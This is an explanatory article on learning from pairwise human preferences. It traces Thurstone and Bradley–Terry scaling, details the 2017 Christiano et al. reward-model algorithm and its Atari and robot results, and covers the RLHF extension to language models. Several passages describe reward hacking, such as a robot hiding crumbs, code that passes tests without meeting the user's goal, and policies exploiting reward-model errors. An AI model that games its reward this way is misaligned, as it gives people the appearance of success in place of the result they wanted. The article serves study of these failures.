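# Learning from Pairwise Human Preferences: The Christiano et al. Framework and Its Limits for Complex Objectives

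## Reinforcement learning, reward functions and the idea of learning from comparisons

Learning from pairwise human preferences is a way to train a computer program towards a goal that nobody has written down as a formula. People compare two examples of the program's behaviour and pick the better one. A second program learns from many such choices to predict which behaviour people will prefer, and its predictions are used to train the first. The method was first used in robotics and video games. Paul Christiano, Jan Leike and colleagues, most of them at the AI companies OpenAI and DeepMind, published its best-known version in 2017. The method is now used mainly to train language models, the systems behind chatbots.

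The method belongs to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, improves by trial and error. At each step the agent receives an observation and responds with an action. Take a robot that should clean a table. Its observation might be a camera image together with the angles of its joints, and its action a small movement of each motor. The *policy* is the rule, here a neural network, by which the agent chooses its actions. The *reward function* gives a number to each step of behaviour, and training adjusts the policy so that the total becomes large. A *clip* is a short stretch of observations and actions, for instance two seconds in which the arm pushes a cloth across the tabletop. (The technical name is trajectory segment.)

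### The trouble with writing a reward by hand

In a video game, the score can serve as the reward. A programmer training a robot to clean a table has no such score and must build a reward from what the robot's sensors measure. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) use this example in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* and warn that a simple, roughly right reward often produces behaviour that scores well without giving people what they wanted.

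Suppose a programmer gives a cleaning robot points whenever its camera detects no crumbs. The robot can earn the full reward by sweeping the crumbs onto the floor, spreading a newspaper over the mess or pointing its camera at the wall. The programmer can add penalties for crumbs on the floor and for newspapers, but each penalty closes only a loophole that somebody has already thought of. A human cleaner given the same badly worded instructions would guess what the programmer meant, but the robot's training depends only on the reward.

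A real case appears in OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a blog post that accompanied the paper. The researchers spent two hours writing a reward that would make Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, turn a backflip. They arrived at this:

$$\text{reward} = \text{backward rotation} \times (1 + 0.3 \times \text{height} + 0.1 \times \text{joint effort} + 0.05 \times \text{backward speed})$$

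The robot did flip, though less elegantly than one the same team trained from comparisons. Getting from "do a backflip" to the numbers 0.3 and 0.05 probably took a lot of trial and error, and the formula has no term for landing upright.

Reward functions are sometimes hard to write because an outcome has no obvious numerical value. A reward function for planning medical treatment, for example, has to assign a number to the patient's death. Drawing on earlier work on medical applications, Akrour, Schoenauer and colleagues (2014) point out in *Programming by Feedback* that any such number is fairly arbitrary, and that its effect on the final policy is hard to investigate except by trial and error.

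### Recognising without being able to demonstrate

When a goal is hard to write down, a person can try demonstrating it. In imitation learning, the agent copies the demonstration. In inverse reinforcement learning, a program uses the demonstration to infer a reward function under which that behaviour would be the best available. Either method would probably work for the table task, since a person can guide a robot's arm by hand. But both need someone who can perform the task with the robot's body, and no person has a body like Hopper's, with its single jointed leg. Most people cannot do a backflip themselves either, but they can easily tell whether a robot has done one.

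The problem is harder with robot swarms, because the goal concerns what the whole group does and nobody can act out the part of one small machine among many. Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag had this case in mind in *Preference-Based Policy Learning* (2011). Their expert only needs to judge which of two behaviours comes closer to the goal, without knowing how to solve the task. They also note that the robot can carry out every behaviour the expert sees, because it produced them itself, whereas a human demonstration may show something the robot's body cannot do.

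### Why a comparison and not a mark out of ten

A rater, the person who judges the behaviour, could also give each clip a score. Christiano and colleagues chose comparisons mainly because they found it much easier for people to compare clips consistently than to score them consistently, especially on the simulated robot tasks. To score consistently, a rater who gives one clip seven out of ten must still remember what a seven looked like several hundred clips later. Comparing two clips side by side does not require the rater to remember earlier clips.

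Comparisons also cancel some of the drift in a rater's judgments. In *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), the psychologist Louis Thurstone gave the example of a judge comparing two specimens of handwriting. A judge in a generous mood will see more merit than usual in both specimens. If the mood raises both by the same amount, separate marks would both be too high, but the choice between the specimens would stay the same. Comparisons also suit taste tests because, as Bradley (1982) explains in *Paired Comparisons*, the senses tire and tasters judge more easily with few samples at a time.

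The drawback of comparisons is that each answer gives very little information. A rater who prefers a spotless table to a slightly smeared one, and a slightly smeared table to one under a pool of bleach, gives the same kind of answer both times, although the second gap is far wider. Recovering the size of the gaps requires a further assumption, and psychologists and statisticians had worked out a usable one long before anyone trained a robot.

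### From handwriting to robots

Thurstone's idea was to let people's inconsistency do the measuring. Each time a judge looks at a specimen, he supposed, it makes an impression that varies around some typical value, and the judge picks whichever specimen makes the stronger impression on that occasion. When two specimens lie far apart in quality, the fluctuations almost never reverse the order. When they lie close together, they often do. So the proportion of judgments that favour one specimen indicates how far apart the two are. In the simplest version, where impressions of every specimen fluctuate equally and independently, the rule is

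$$S_1 - S_2 = \sqrt{2}\; x_{12}$$

Here $S_1$ and $S_2$ are the positions of the two specimens on the scale, and $x_{12}$ is the number of standard deviations that corresponds, on a normal curve, to the proportion of judgments in favour of the first. A specimen favoured in 76 per cent of judgments sits one unit above the other, where a unit is the spread of impressions that a single specimen produces. Thurstone called the scale "at best an artificial construct". He meant the law primarily for one observer judging the same pairs many times, but he thought it safe to extend to a group of judges provided that prejudices for or against particular features of the specimens did not split the group.

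Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published the version that machine learning now uses in 1952. By Bradley's account his interest in the subject came from testing tastes, smells and other sensations for which no natural measuring scale exists. The *Bradley–Terry model* gives every item a positive strength $\pi$ and sets

$$P(i \text{ preferred to } j) = \frac{\pi_i}{\pi_i + \pi_j}$$

If each item's score is the logarithm of its strength, the probability that one item is preferred to another depends only on the difference between their scores, through an S-shaped logistic curve. Bradley retells an example from the 1952 work in which two judges compared roast pork from pigs on three diets, each judging every pair of diets five times. The first judge's choices gave the diets strengths of 0.05, 0.47 and 0.47, so the model predicts that the second diet will beat the first nine times in ten. The second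 judge's choices gave 0.53, 0.30 and 0.17, nearly the reverse order. Fitting the model to pooled choices produces a single scale even when the judges' preferences differ. Here the pooled strengths are 0.25, 0.43 and 0.33, which puts the second judge's favourite diet last.

The mathematician Ernst Zermelo devised the formula in the late 1920s to rate chess players, before it became known as the Bradley-Terry model. The Elo ratings of modern chess are closely related to it. Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, list applications from journal citations to wine tasting, and note that Thurstone's model and Bradley and Terry's usually give very similar results in practice.

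Researchers began using paired judgments in reinforcement learning around 2011. In the system that Akrour and colleagues built that year, a robot demonstrated a policy, an expert ranked it against earlier ones, and a program fitted a score to the rankings and used it to search for a better policy to show next. The program grouped the robot's sensor and motor readings into typical situations and described each run by the fraction of time the robot spent in each. It learned a weight for every situation, and the score was the weighted sum of these fractions. In one modest task, a robot had to reach a spot in a maze, and in another, a pair of robots had to move in step.

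A year later, in *APRIL*, Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2012) selected the demonstrations more cleverly so that the expert would have fewer to rank. They tested this on getting a car up a mountain and on a simulated cancer treatment in which the policy sets the drug dose. About 15 rankings were enough to match inverse reinforcement learning, which had the advantage of a full expert demonstration. However, the rankings came from a *synthetic rater*, a program that stands in for a person and prefers whichever option scores higher on a known measure. In the cancer task, it preferred the run that ended with the smaller sum of tumour size and toxicity. By 2014, Akrour and colleagues had taught Nao, a humanoid robot, to reach a target pose such as a raised hand. This took 10 comparisons when they described the robot's situation with 13 possible states, and 24 comparisons when they used 20 states.

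In all this work the expert had to watch whole runs. Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli, in *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries* (2012), instead asked the rater to compare two short runs, mostly ten steps long, that started from the same situation. Their model assumes that the rater has an ideal policy in mind and prefers the run that more closely resembles what that policy would have done. They too used a synthetic rater, and they tested the method on four standard problems.

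Christiano and colleagues describe the systems built before 2017 as relying on hand-coded features, meaning a list of relevant quantities that the designer draws up in advance. That is only partly fair to Akrour's group, which in 2011 and 2012 used a clustering routine to build the list from the robot's own data. But the learned score was still a weighted sum over such a list, and the policies were tiny, with 37 adjustable numbers in the network that drove the mountain car.

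The 2017 paper used the same basic loop on a larger scale. A deep neural network, the *reward model*, learned to predict reward from people's comparisons without any such list, and a second network served as the policy. The tasks were Atari games and simulated robots, some with dozens of joints and other degrees of freedom. Most of the raters were contractors with no knowledge of the algorithm, who read one or two sentences about the task and then compared clips of one to two seconds. Unlike Wilson's pairs, the two clips generally began in different situations. Using short clips reduced the human time needed per comparison. Christiano and colleagues estimated that they gathered about a hundred times as many comparisons as Akrour's group with less than ten times as much human time.

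The reward model also reduces the amount of human feedback needed. Training a deep network by reinforcement learning can take hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, far more than anyone could watch. Once the reward model has learned from a sample of comparisons, it can score everything else the agent does. People in these experiments gave feedback on less than one per cent of the agent's interactions with its environment.

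### Two answers in place of two clips

The same method applies to language models with few changes. The policy is the language model, the situation is a user's prompt, and the behaviour is the answer. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) describes the usual procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (*RLHF*), in three stages. Developers first train the model to imitate good sample answers. Raters then compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and a reward model learns from their choices to score each answer. The scores still rely on Bradley and Terry's assumption that the probability of a rater preferring one answer depends only on the difference between the two scores. The comparisons are simpler in one respect than those in the 2017 experiments, because both answers start from the same prompt.

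In the third stage reinforcement learning adjusts the policy towards answers with high scores, subject to a penalty for drifting away from the model that the first stage produced. The quantity to maximise, averaged over prompts and answers, is

$$r(x, y) - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

where $r(x,y)$ is the score of answer $y$ to prompt $x$, $\pi$ is the policy under training and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model it started from. The *KL divergence* measures how far the first has moved from the second, and it grows as the policy comes to favour answers that the starting model would seldom have given. The number $\beta$ sets the price of moving. With $\beta$ at 0.5, the ideal policy raises the odds of an answer by a factor of about seven against an alternative that scores one point lower. Without the penalty it would give only the single top-scoring answer to each prompt,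 however odd that answer was. Several newer methods, of which Direct Preference Optimization is the best known, skip the separate reward model and adjust the policy directly from the comparisons.

Raheja and Pochhi still describe RLHF as the canonical approach, but human comparisons are not the only possible source of reward for a language model. Where a program can check the answer, as with a sum or a piece of code that has to pass a set of tests, the check can supply the reward. Automatic checks suit tasks with a definite right answer but are little help with the tone of a condolence letter. They also bring back the loopholes of hand-written rewards, since code can pass every test and still not do what the user wanted. Another language model can also compare answers in place of a human, which leaves the same questions about how consistent the judge is, what information it has and whether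 it favours the right thing.

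## How the 2017 algorithm turns comparisons into a reward and a policy

The 2017 experiments ran the stages of RLHF at the same time, whereas language-model developers usually run them one after another. While the agent practised, contractors compared clips of its recent behaviour, and a program kept refitting the reward model to their answers. The Atari game Pong, a version of table tennis with one paddle on each side of the screen, is simple enough to illustrate the whole loop.

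### Three processes at once

One process trains the policy. As the agent plays Pong, the reward model supplies a number at each step in place of the points the game would award. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm then adjusts the policy to increase the total of these numbers. In principle any such algorithm would work, because it uses a learned reward exactly as it would use a hand-written one. Because the learned reward function keeps changing, Christiano and colleagues preferred policy gradient methods, which tolerate such changes. These methods make an action more likely if it led to more reward than usual. The choice turned out not to be critical. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) had comparable success with deep Q-learning, which estimates how much reward each action will eventually bring.

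Another process collects the comparisons by showing a rater pairs of clips from the agent's recent play. The clips last about 1.7 seconds in the Atari games and 1.5 seconds in the robot tasks. *Learning through human feedback* (Leike, Martic and Legg, 2017) shows the screen that raters used, with two clips side by side and four buttons underneath: left is better, right is better, it's a tie, can't tell. Contractors had written instructions to pick the clip in which better things happen, and to judge only what they could see happening. In Pong, knocking the ball past the opponent's paddle was good and missing it was bad. Raters were not supposed to consider how the agent had got into its situation, so a player got no credit for having more lives left. Each answer took three to five seconds on average.

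The remaining process fits the reward model to the answers. A database stores each answer with its two clips, excluding "can't tell" answers. As the fit improves, the updated reward model goes to the process that trains the policy, and the agent's next games produce new clips to compare.

The processes run asynchronously, so the agent does not wait for a rater. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, regard this as key to making the method practical, since nobody has to be present for the whole of the agent's training. In a GitHub reproduction of OpenAI and DeepMind's work, the agent's process sends a clip only when the queue to the rater is empty and otherwise discards it, because clips are easy to produce. The program keeps every answer, since each one takes a rater's time. Ibarz and colleagues instead ran 500 rounds, in each of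 which the agent played 100,000 steps with a fixed reward model before they collected more comparisons and refitted the model.

The policy and the reward model both start with random weights, so the earliest clips show an agent moving its paddle randomly. These clips are still useful because the paddle sometimes hits the ball by luck. In the Atari games, Christiano and colleagues collected 500 comparisons of such play and trained the reward model on them before training the policy. Otherwise, the policy might have adapted to the untrained reward model's meaningless outputs and never recovered.

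### From rewards to a predicted choice

Raters never give a reward, so the reward model has no correct numbers to copy. Christiano and colleagues instead used its rewards to predict which clip a rater would choose, and trained it on the errors in those predictions. The prediction comes from this formula:

$$\hat P[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2] = \frac{\exp \sum_t \hat r(o^1_t, a^1_t)}{\exp \sum_t \hat r(o^1_t, a^1_t) + \exp \sum_t \hat r(o^2_t, a^2_t)}$$

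Here $\sigma^1$ and $\sigma^2$ are the two clips, and $\succ$ means "is preferred to". The observation and action at step $t$ of the first clip are $o^1_t$ and $a^1_t$, and $\hat r$ is the reward the model predicts for them. Hats mark estimates. $\sum_t$ adds up the rewards over all the steps of a clip, and $\exp$ raises $e$, about 2.718, to the power of that sum. In the Atari games, the model's input was the last four observations and no action.

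The sum of the rewards within one clip is its *partial return*. If $R_1$ and $R_2$ are the partial returns of the two clips, the formula is the same as

$$\log \frac{\hat P[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2]}{\hat P[\sigma^2 \succ \sigma^1]} = R_1 - R_2$$

The left-hand side is the *log-odds*, the logarithm of the ratio between the probability of choosing one clip and the probability of choosing the other. This is the Bradley–Terry model, with $\exp R$ as the strength of a clip. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) sets out the language-model version, in which the network usually gives one score to a whole answer, so there are no per-step rewards to add up.

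Take two very short clips of three steps each. The reward model gives the steps of the first clip 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1, and those of the second 0.2, −0.3 and 0.1. The partial returns are 1.0 and 0.0, and the predicted chance that the rater prefers the first clip is

$$\frac{e^{1.0}}{e^{1.0} + e^{0.0}} = \frac{2.718}{3.718} = 73.1\%$$

Partial returns of 6.0 and 5.0 would give the same prediction, because only the difference between them matters. Adding 5 to the reward of every step in the game would also leave every prediction about two clips of equal length unchanged, so the comparisons cannot determine the reward's absolute level. This causes problems later, when episodes can differ in length.

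Adding up the rewards for each step also means assuming that raters don't care when in the clip something good happens. Christiano and colleagues chose the plain sum, but note that they could have given later steps less weight or estimated from the data how much less weight raters give them.

### Scoring the predictions

The loss measures how badly the reward model's predictions fit the answers, and training changes the network's weights to make it smaller:

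$$\text{loss} = -\sum_{\text{answers}} \big( \mu_1 \log \hat P_1 + \mu_2 \log \hat P_2 \big)$$

The sum runs over all the answers in the database. $\hat P_1$ is the predicted probability that the rater prefers the first clip of a pair, and $\hat P_2 = 1 - \hat P_1$ is the probability for the second. $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ represent the rater's answer: 1 and 0 for the first clip, 0 and 1 for the second, and 0.5 each for a tie. This is the cross-entropy loss, with natural logarithms. If the rater chose one of the clips, the loss for that answer is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to that choice.

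If the predicted probability that the rater prefers the first clip is 73.1 per cent, the loss is 0.31 when the rater picks that clip and 1.31 when the rater picks the second. If the first clip's partial return is higher by 3, the losses are 0.05 and 3.05. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) gives the same values for a reward model that scores language-model answers. The difference between the two losses always equals the gap between the partial returns, so a more confident prediction lowers the loss very little when it is right and raises it a lot when it is wrong.

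Ties also train the reward model. In the example, a tie would give a loss of 0.81. The loss for a tie reaches its minimum of 0.69 only when the two partial returns are equal, so training on ties brings the predicted rewards closer together. Ties become a problem when they make up too many of the comparisons. In games where points are rare, such as Montezuma's Revenge, Ibarz and colleagues found that a large share of pairs contained no points in either clip.

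A rater's choice between two Pong clips covers 50 steps, 25 in each clip, and doesn't indicate which steps mattered. If the rater picks the first clip, training pushes the predicted reward up equally for each of its steps and down equally for each step of the other clip. Differences between steps emerge over many comparisons. Because the network's input is only four frames at a time, it has to give those frames the same reward in any clip. Frames in which the ball slips past the opponent appear mostly in clips that raters choose, so their predicted reward rises. Frames in which the ball crosses the middle of the court appear about as often in rejected clips as in chosen ones, so the pushes roughly cancel.

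Thurstone's idea was to infer how far apart two options are from how inconsistently people choose between them. This fails with a synthetic rater that always picks the higher-scoring clip. Ibarz and colleagues observe that such a rater prefers 11 points to 10 just as consistently as it prefers 100 to 10, so the reward model can learn that the second gap is larger only if other pairs happen to link these amounts.

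### Allowing for slips

Contractors could answer with the arrow keys, and anyone who presses an arrow key a few thousand times will sometimes press the wrong one. The plain formula makes no room for this. As the gap between two clips grows, the predicted chance of a wrong answer shrinks towards zero. Christiano and colleagues argue that people do not behave like that, because some chance of a mistake remains however obvious the right answer is. They therefore assumed that a rater answers at random 10 per cent of the time. Ibarz and colleagues, who kept the assumption, write it out as

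$$\hat P_e = 0.9\,\hat P + 0.05$$

The plain formula applies in the other 90 per cent of cases, and the 0.05 is there because a random answer favours each clip half the time. In the example, 73.1 per cent becomes 70.8 per cent. The loss is now 0.35 if the rater agrees with the prediction and 1.23 if not. That changes little, but larger gaps behave very differently:

| Gap between partial returns | Predicted chance, plain formula | Predicted chance with 10% random answers | Loss from a contrary answer, plain formula | Loss from a contrary answer with 10% random answers |
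|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.1% | 70.8% | 1.31 | 1.23 |
| 3 | 95.3% | 90.7% | 3.05 | 2.38 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 94.4% | 5.01 | 2.88 |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 95.0% | 10.00 | 2.99 |

The corrected prediction can never exceed 95 per cent (0.9 + 0.05), even if the plain formula gives certainty. A single contrary answer therefore adds at most about 3 to the loss.

Assuming that some answers are random protects the fit from mistakes by changing the slope of the loss, which determines how strongly an answer affects the reward model. Suppose many sensible answers have led the model to score two clips 10 points apart, and then someone chooses the wrong clip by accident. Under the plain formula, the loss from that answer falls by almost exactly 1 for every point by which the gap narrows, which is about the steepest slope possible. With the assumption of random answers, it falls by about 0.0008 per point,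 so the mistake barely changes the reward model. At a gap of 1, where a contrary answer may well be a considered judgement, the assumption only reduces the slope from 0.73 to 0.61.

This protection against rater mistakes also weakens corrections. If the reward model is confident but wrong about a pair, a rater's correct answer has very little effect, because the calculation treats corrections and mistakes the same way. This probably did limited harm in 2017, since other parts of the algorithm discourage very large gaps between predicted rewards.

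Psychophysicists, who study how well people can tell one stimulus from another, make the same allowance and call the slips lapses. *Psychophysical measurements in children* calculates that people who lapse on 5 per cent of trials can score at most 97.5 per cent. Psychophysicists often estimate the lapse rate from the data. *Enhancing simulations with intra-subject variability for improved psychophysical assessments*, for example, fits the ceiling within a range of 90 to 100 per cent. Christiano and colleagues instead assumed in advance that people answer at random 10 per cent of the time, which looks reasonable, if slightly low. That rate would produce mistakes on 5 per cent of obvious pairs, and Ibarz and colleagues observed mistake rates between 5 and 10 per cent in their experiments with people.

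Some later implementations have dropped the allowance for random answers. The open-source library imitation, which includes the 2017 algorithm, sets the share of random answers to zero by default. The GitHub reproduction also left out the allowance, and it still trained agents to play Pong from a synthetic rater's choices and to keep level with other cars in the racing game Enduro from a person's choices.

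### Keeping the reward model from memorising

A deep network can fit a few thousand comparisons by memorising peculiarities of the clips, which would make its rewards for new behaviour unreliable. Christiano and colleagues took several precautions against this.

Christiano et al. trained an ensemble of three reward models. Each model learns from its own random sample of the comparison database, drawn with replacement and equal in size to the database. Some comparisons therefore appear more than once in a sample and others not at all, so the three models make somewhat different mistakes. The policy trains on the average of their rewards, which partly cancels out these mistakes.

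Christiano et al. also held back a fraction $1/e$ of the data, about 37 per cent, from the training of each model, which is roughly the share of comparisons that the random draw misses anyway. If the loss is much higher on the held-out answers than on the training answers, the model has begun to memorise. The remedy is regularisation, here a penalty on large network weights, which favours smoother reward functions. The program adjusts the penalty during training to keep the held-out loss between 1.1 and 1.5 times the training loss. In some tasks, including the Atari games, they added dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training so that no prediction depends on only a few connections.

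Before averaging the three models, the program normalises each one's rewards to a mean of zero and a fixed standard deviation. Otherwise, the model with the widest spread would dominate the average. Normalising also helps train the policy. Doubling every reward would leave the best policy unchanged but raise a predicted probability of 73 per cent to 88 per cent, so the scale that best predicts raters' choices can be a poor one for the reinforcement learning algorithm. Ibarz and colleagues report that deep reinforcement learning is very sensitive to this scale. Christiano and colleagues set the standard deviation to 1 in the robot tasks and 0.05 in the Atari games, where the smaller value let them keep the settings they used for training on the real game reward.

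### Which pairs to show

An agent produces far more clips than anyone can compare, so the algorithm has to choose which pairs to send to the rater. Christiano and colleagues drew ten times as many candidate pairs as they needed, had each of the three reward models predict the rater's choice for every pair, and sent the pairs on which the models' predictions varied most.

Suppose the three models give the left clip a 90, 50 and 10 per cent chance of being preferred. At least two of them must be badly wrong, and a human's answer will help correct them. If all three give 50 per cent, the average is the same but the variance is zero. The clips may be equally good, so another answer would add little. *Offline Preference-Based Apprenticeship Learning* (2021) uses a cruder version that counts only which clip each model scores higher. If a fraction $p$ of the models scores the left clip higher, the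 variance is $p(1-p)$. With three models, this is 0 when they all score the same clip higher and 2/9 when they split two to one, so all split pairs rank equally.

Choosing clips by ensemble disagreement is sensible, but the evidence for it is weak. Christiano and colleagues called it a crude approximation and found that it made performance worse in some tasks. Ibarz and colleagues saw no improvement over picking clips at random, and dropped the ensemble because it slowed updates. Early tests for the GitHub reproduction also favoured random pairs. One possible reason, given in its documentation, is that disagreement is highest on strange clips, which leaves fewer answers for the common situations that make up most of the game.

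Newer work finds slightly more benefit in selecting which pairs to compare. *LEMUR* (2026), on learning from raters with conflicting aims, tests a sampler that also draws ten candidates for every pair it uses but picks the ones whose outcome is most uncertain. The gain was modest, since random sampling recovered most of the achievable performance. The amount of behaviour each comparison covered mattered much more than how the pairs were selected.

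Christiano and colleagues would have preferred to choose each pair by how useful they expected its answer to be. A related measure, information gain, estimates how much an answer would narrow down the possible reward functions. Choosing pairs by information gain is now the leading method for small reward models, according to *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026), but information gain is hard to compute for large networks, where ensemble disagreement remains the most common uncertainty-based method.

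### When to ask

Comparisons made on the first day soon go out of date. An agent that has learned to return the ball in Pong reaches situations that never came up when it moved at random, and the reward model needs answers about those too. But a poor reward model at the start sends the policy in the wrong direction. Christiano and colleagues therefore asked for many comparisons early and fewer later, without stopping. In the Atari games, the rate after $T$ frames of play was roughly proportional to

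$$\frac{5{,}000{,}000}{T + 5{,}000{,}000}$$

This schedule halves the rate of comparisons after 5 million frames and cuts it to a tenth of its starting value after 45 million, near the end of a 50-million-frame run. The robot tasks first drew a quarter of all their comparisons from the untrained policy, then followed the same curve with 2 million in place of 5 million. With human raters, the schedule was only approximate because contractors worked at uneven rates.

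The Atari reward models trained only on the latest 3,000 comparisons. Otherwise, old comparisons of clumsy play would have increasingly outnumbered the newer ones. If the comparisons stop while the policy keeps training, the policy can learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes, a problem discussed in a later section.

### Removing hints about the goal

In these experiments, the comparisons were supposed to be the only source of information about the goal, but Atari games display the score on screen. A reward model could learn to predict reward from the score instead of the play, so Christiano and colleagues covered the score with a black patch in all seven games. They also blanked out the count of remaining enemies in BeamRider and the speedometer in Enduro.

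The end of an episode can also reveal the goal, though less obviously. In CartPole, a standard exercise in balancing a pole on a cart, the episode ends when the pole falls. If every step earns the same positive reward, the agent collects more by keeping the pole up, so it learns to balance the pole even though the reward contains no information about it. In MountainCar, the episode ends when the car reaches the top, so any constant negative reward teaches the agent to get there quickly. According to the documentation for the imitation library, an algorithm can solve both tasks by learning a single bit, the sign of the reward.

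Comparisons between clips of equal length leave an additive constant in the reward undetermined. Adding 5 to the reward at every step, for example, doesn't change any predicted preference between such clips. If episodes vary in length, however, the constant can determine whether the agent tries to survive or to finish early. If all episodes are equally long, it adds the same amount to every total and cannot affect the policy.

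Christiano and colleagues therefore removed variable-length episodes. When a simulated robot fell over, the episode continued, and the task's true reward included a penalty for falling that the agent had to learn from the comparisons. The Atari games still restarted when the player lost, but the agent received no signal that this had happened, so its play formed one continuous episode. Synthetic raters penalized clips in which a game ended, except in Pong. In Seaquest, where a submarine must surface for air, the agents that Ibarz and colleagues trained never learned to surface, because the penalty for running out of air was smaller than the reward from the extra time spent shooting enemies.

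### What the formula takes for granted

None of these additions changes how the algorithm interprets an answer. It treats each one as a noisy reading of the difference between two sums of rewards, and then trains a policy on the result. For that to produce the behaviour people want, the following has to be at least roughly true:

1. A single reward function lies behind the choices. Each clip has one number, and the log-odds of choosing one clip over another equal the difference between their numbers, whatever else sets the clips apart.
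2. A clip is worth the sum of its steps. Their order does not matter, and neither does anything that came before the clip or would have followed it.
3. A rater's standards stay the same. Shown the same pair again a week later, the rater has the same probability of choosing each clip.
4. All raters want the same thing. The formula has no term for who gave an answer, so the fit treats a group of contractors as one person.
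5. Raters can see everything that matters to the goal, and the reward model's inputs contain it too.
6. Mistakes have no direction. Random slips largely cancel over many comparisons, but a steady liking for clips that merely look good becomes part of the learned reward.
7. The reward model stays accurate on the behaviour that the policy arrives at by maximising it, including behaviour that nobody has ever compared.

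## What the 2017 experiments showed, and how complex their goals were

Most of the 2017 experiments used tasks that already had a reward function. Christiano and colleagues hid it from the agent, trained the agent on comparisons, and then scored the result with the hidden function. This let them measure performance exactly, but only on tasks that don't need the method. For goals without a reward function, they could only watch the agent and judge whether it did what they wanted.

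### Eight simulated robots

The eight robot tasks ranged from balancing a pole on a cart to making a four-legged robot called Ant run. Christiano and colleagues trained some agents on 700 human comparisons and others on 350, 700 or 1,400 comparisons from a synthetic rater. For reference, they trained agents directly on the true reward.

With 700 comparisons, the agents nearly matched direct training on all eight tasks, though their results were less stable. With 1,400 synthetic comparisons, they did slightly better than direct training, which surprised the researchers. This was possibly because the learned reward was better shaped, meaning that it was given for progress as well as for success. If high reward usually follows a behaviour, the reward model learns to score that behaviour positively too, so the agent gets useful feedback earlier. The agents that learned from comparisons also trained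 with an adjusted bonus for trying varied actions, which may explain part of the improvement.

Human comparisons were usually a little less effective than synthetic ones. On the worst tasks they were half as efficient, so 700 human comparisons were about as useful as 350 synthetic ones. The exception was Ant, where human comparisons clearly worked better. The researchers had asked raters to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright, which turned out to help it learn to run. The true reward also included a bonus for staying upright, but a cruder one. The Ant result is therefore weaker evidence for human judgement than it seems, because the human raters had a better description of the goal than the synthetic rater did.

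Contractors labeled six of the eight tasks. Time ran short, so one of the researchers supplied the comparisons for the other two, Cheetah (a running robot) and Reacher (an arm that has to touch a target).

### Seven Atari games

The Atari results were more mixed. With synthetic comparisons, agents matched or came close to the performance of direct training on BeamRider and Pong after only 3,300 comparisons. On Seaquest and Qbert, they learned more slowly but eventually came close to that performance. They never reached it on Space Invaders or Breakout, though they often cleared the first level of Space Invaders and scored 20 points in Breakout, or 50 with enough comparisons.

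In the version with human feedback, contractors gave 5,500 comparisons per game. On most games these worked about as well as the same number of synthetic comparisons or slightly worse, and often about as well as 40 per cent fewer synthetic ones. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the shortfall came from contractors' mistakes, from inconsistency between contractors on the same run, or from uneven rates of work, which left too many comparisons bunched around whatever the agent was doing at the time. The experiment cannot separate these causes, which matters because better scheduling would fix the bunching but not the disagreement between contractors.

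In Enduro, training on human comparisons worked better than direct training. The game rewards the player for passing cars, and an agent that steers at random hardly ever passes one, so it has almost nothing to learn from. The synthetic rater helped little because it only picked the clip with the higher reward. Contractors tended to favour any progress towards passing a car, even when no pass followed, so the useful shaping came from the raters themselves, unlike with Ant. Leike and colleagues describe the final play as superhuman, although deep Q-learning did about as well when trained on the game's own score.

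In Qbert, by contrast, the agent that learned from human comparisons never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of the game are confusing and hard to evaluate. Leike and colleagues write that in games like Qbert and Breakout the system "failed to work at all". This is hard to reconcile with the 20 to 50 points that agents trained on synthetic comparisons scored in Breakout, unless they meant only the run with human comparisons.

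### One run per curve

The synthetic results are averages over five runs for the robots and three for the games, but each human result comes from a single run. This matters because reinforcement learning depends heavily on luck. An agent's random starting weights and first random actions affect what it discovers, and what it learns later builds on that.

Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, trained the Cheetah robot ten times with the learning algorithm that Christiano et al. used for their robots. They changed only the random seed, the number that fixes all the random choices. When they split the runs into two groups of five and averaged each group, the two learning curves differed so much that a standard statistical test gave a p-value of 0.0016. A researcher comparing two methods could have mistaken such a difference for a real improvement.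 Atari has the same problem. Agarwal, Schwarzer and Castro (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, found that conclusions from average scores on a common Atari benchmark often differed substantially from those of a fuller statistical analysis.

*Lessons Learned Reproducing a Deep Reinforcement Learning Paper*, an account of the GitHub reproduction of the 2017 paper, describes the problem in a much easier task, in which the agent only had to move a dot to the centre of a square. Settings that had worked once then succeeded in only one of three repeat runs.

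The broad result from 2017 is fairly reliable, because agents learned from human comparisons on most of fifteen tasks, and luck is unlikely to explain that many successes. Claims about any single task are much less certain. In a second run, the advantage of human feedback on Ant might have been smaller, or the Qbert agent might have got past the first level.

Newer experiments with repeated runs are consistent with the 2017 averages. *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares human and synthetic raters on seven sets of recorded robot behaviour, with five runs for each. The average score was 75.5 with human raters and 78.6 with synthetic ones. Two datasets of a walking robot account for the whole gap, and on one of them the score was 90.8 with human raters and 108.1 with synthetic ones. *Residual Reward Models* (2025)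 also reports five runs, in which a robot learned to open a window from 400 comparisons by five volunteers. However, each clip's total reward was shown above it as a rough guide, so the volunteers could choose partly by comparing the totals.

### Behaviours that no game or simulator rewarded

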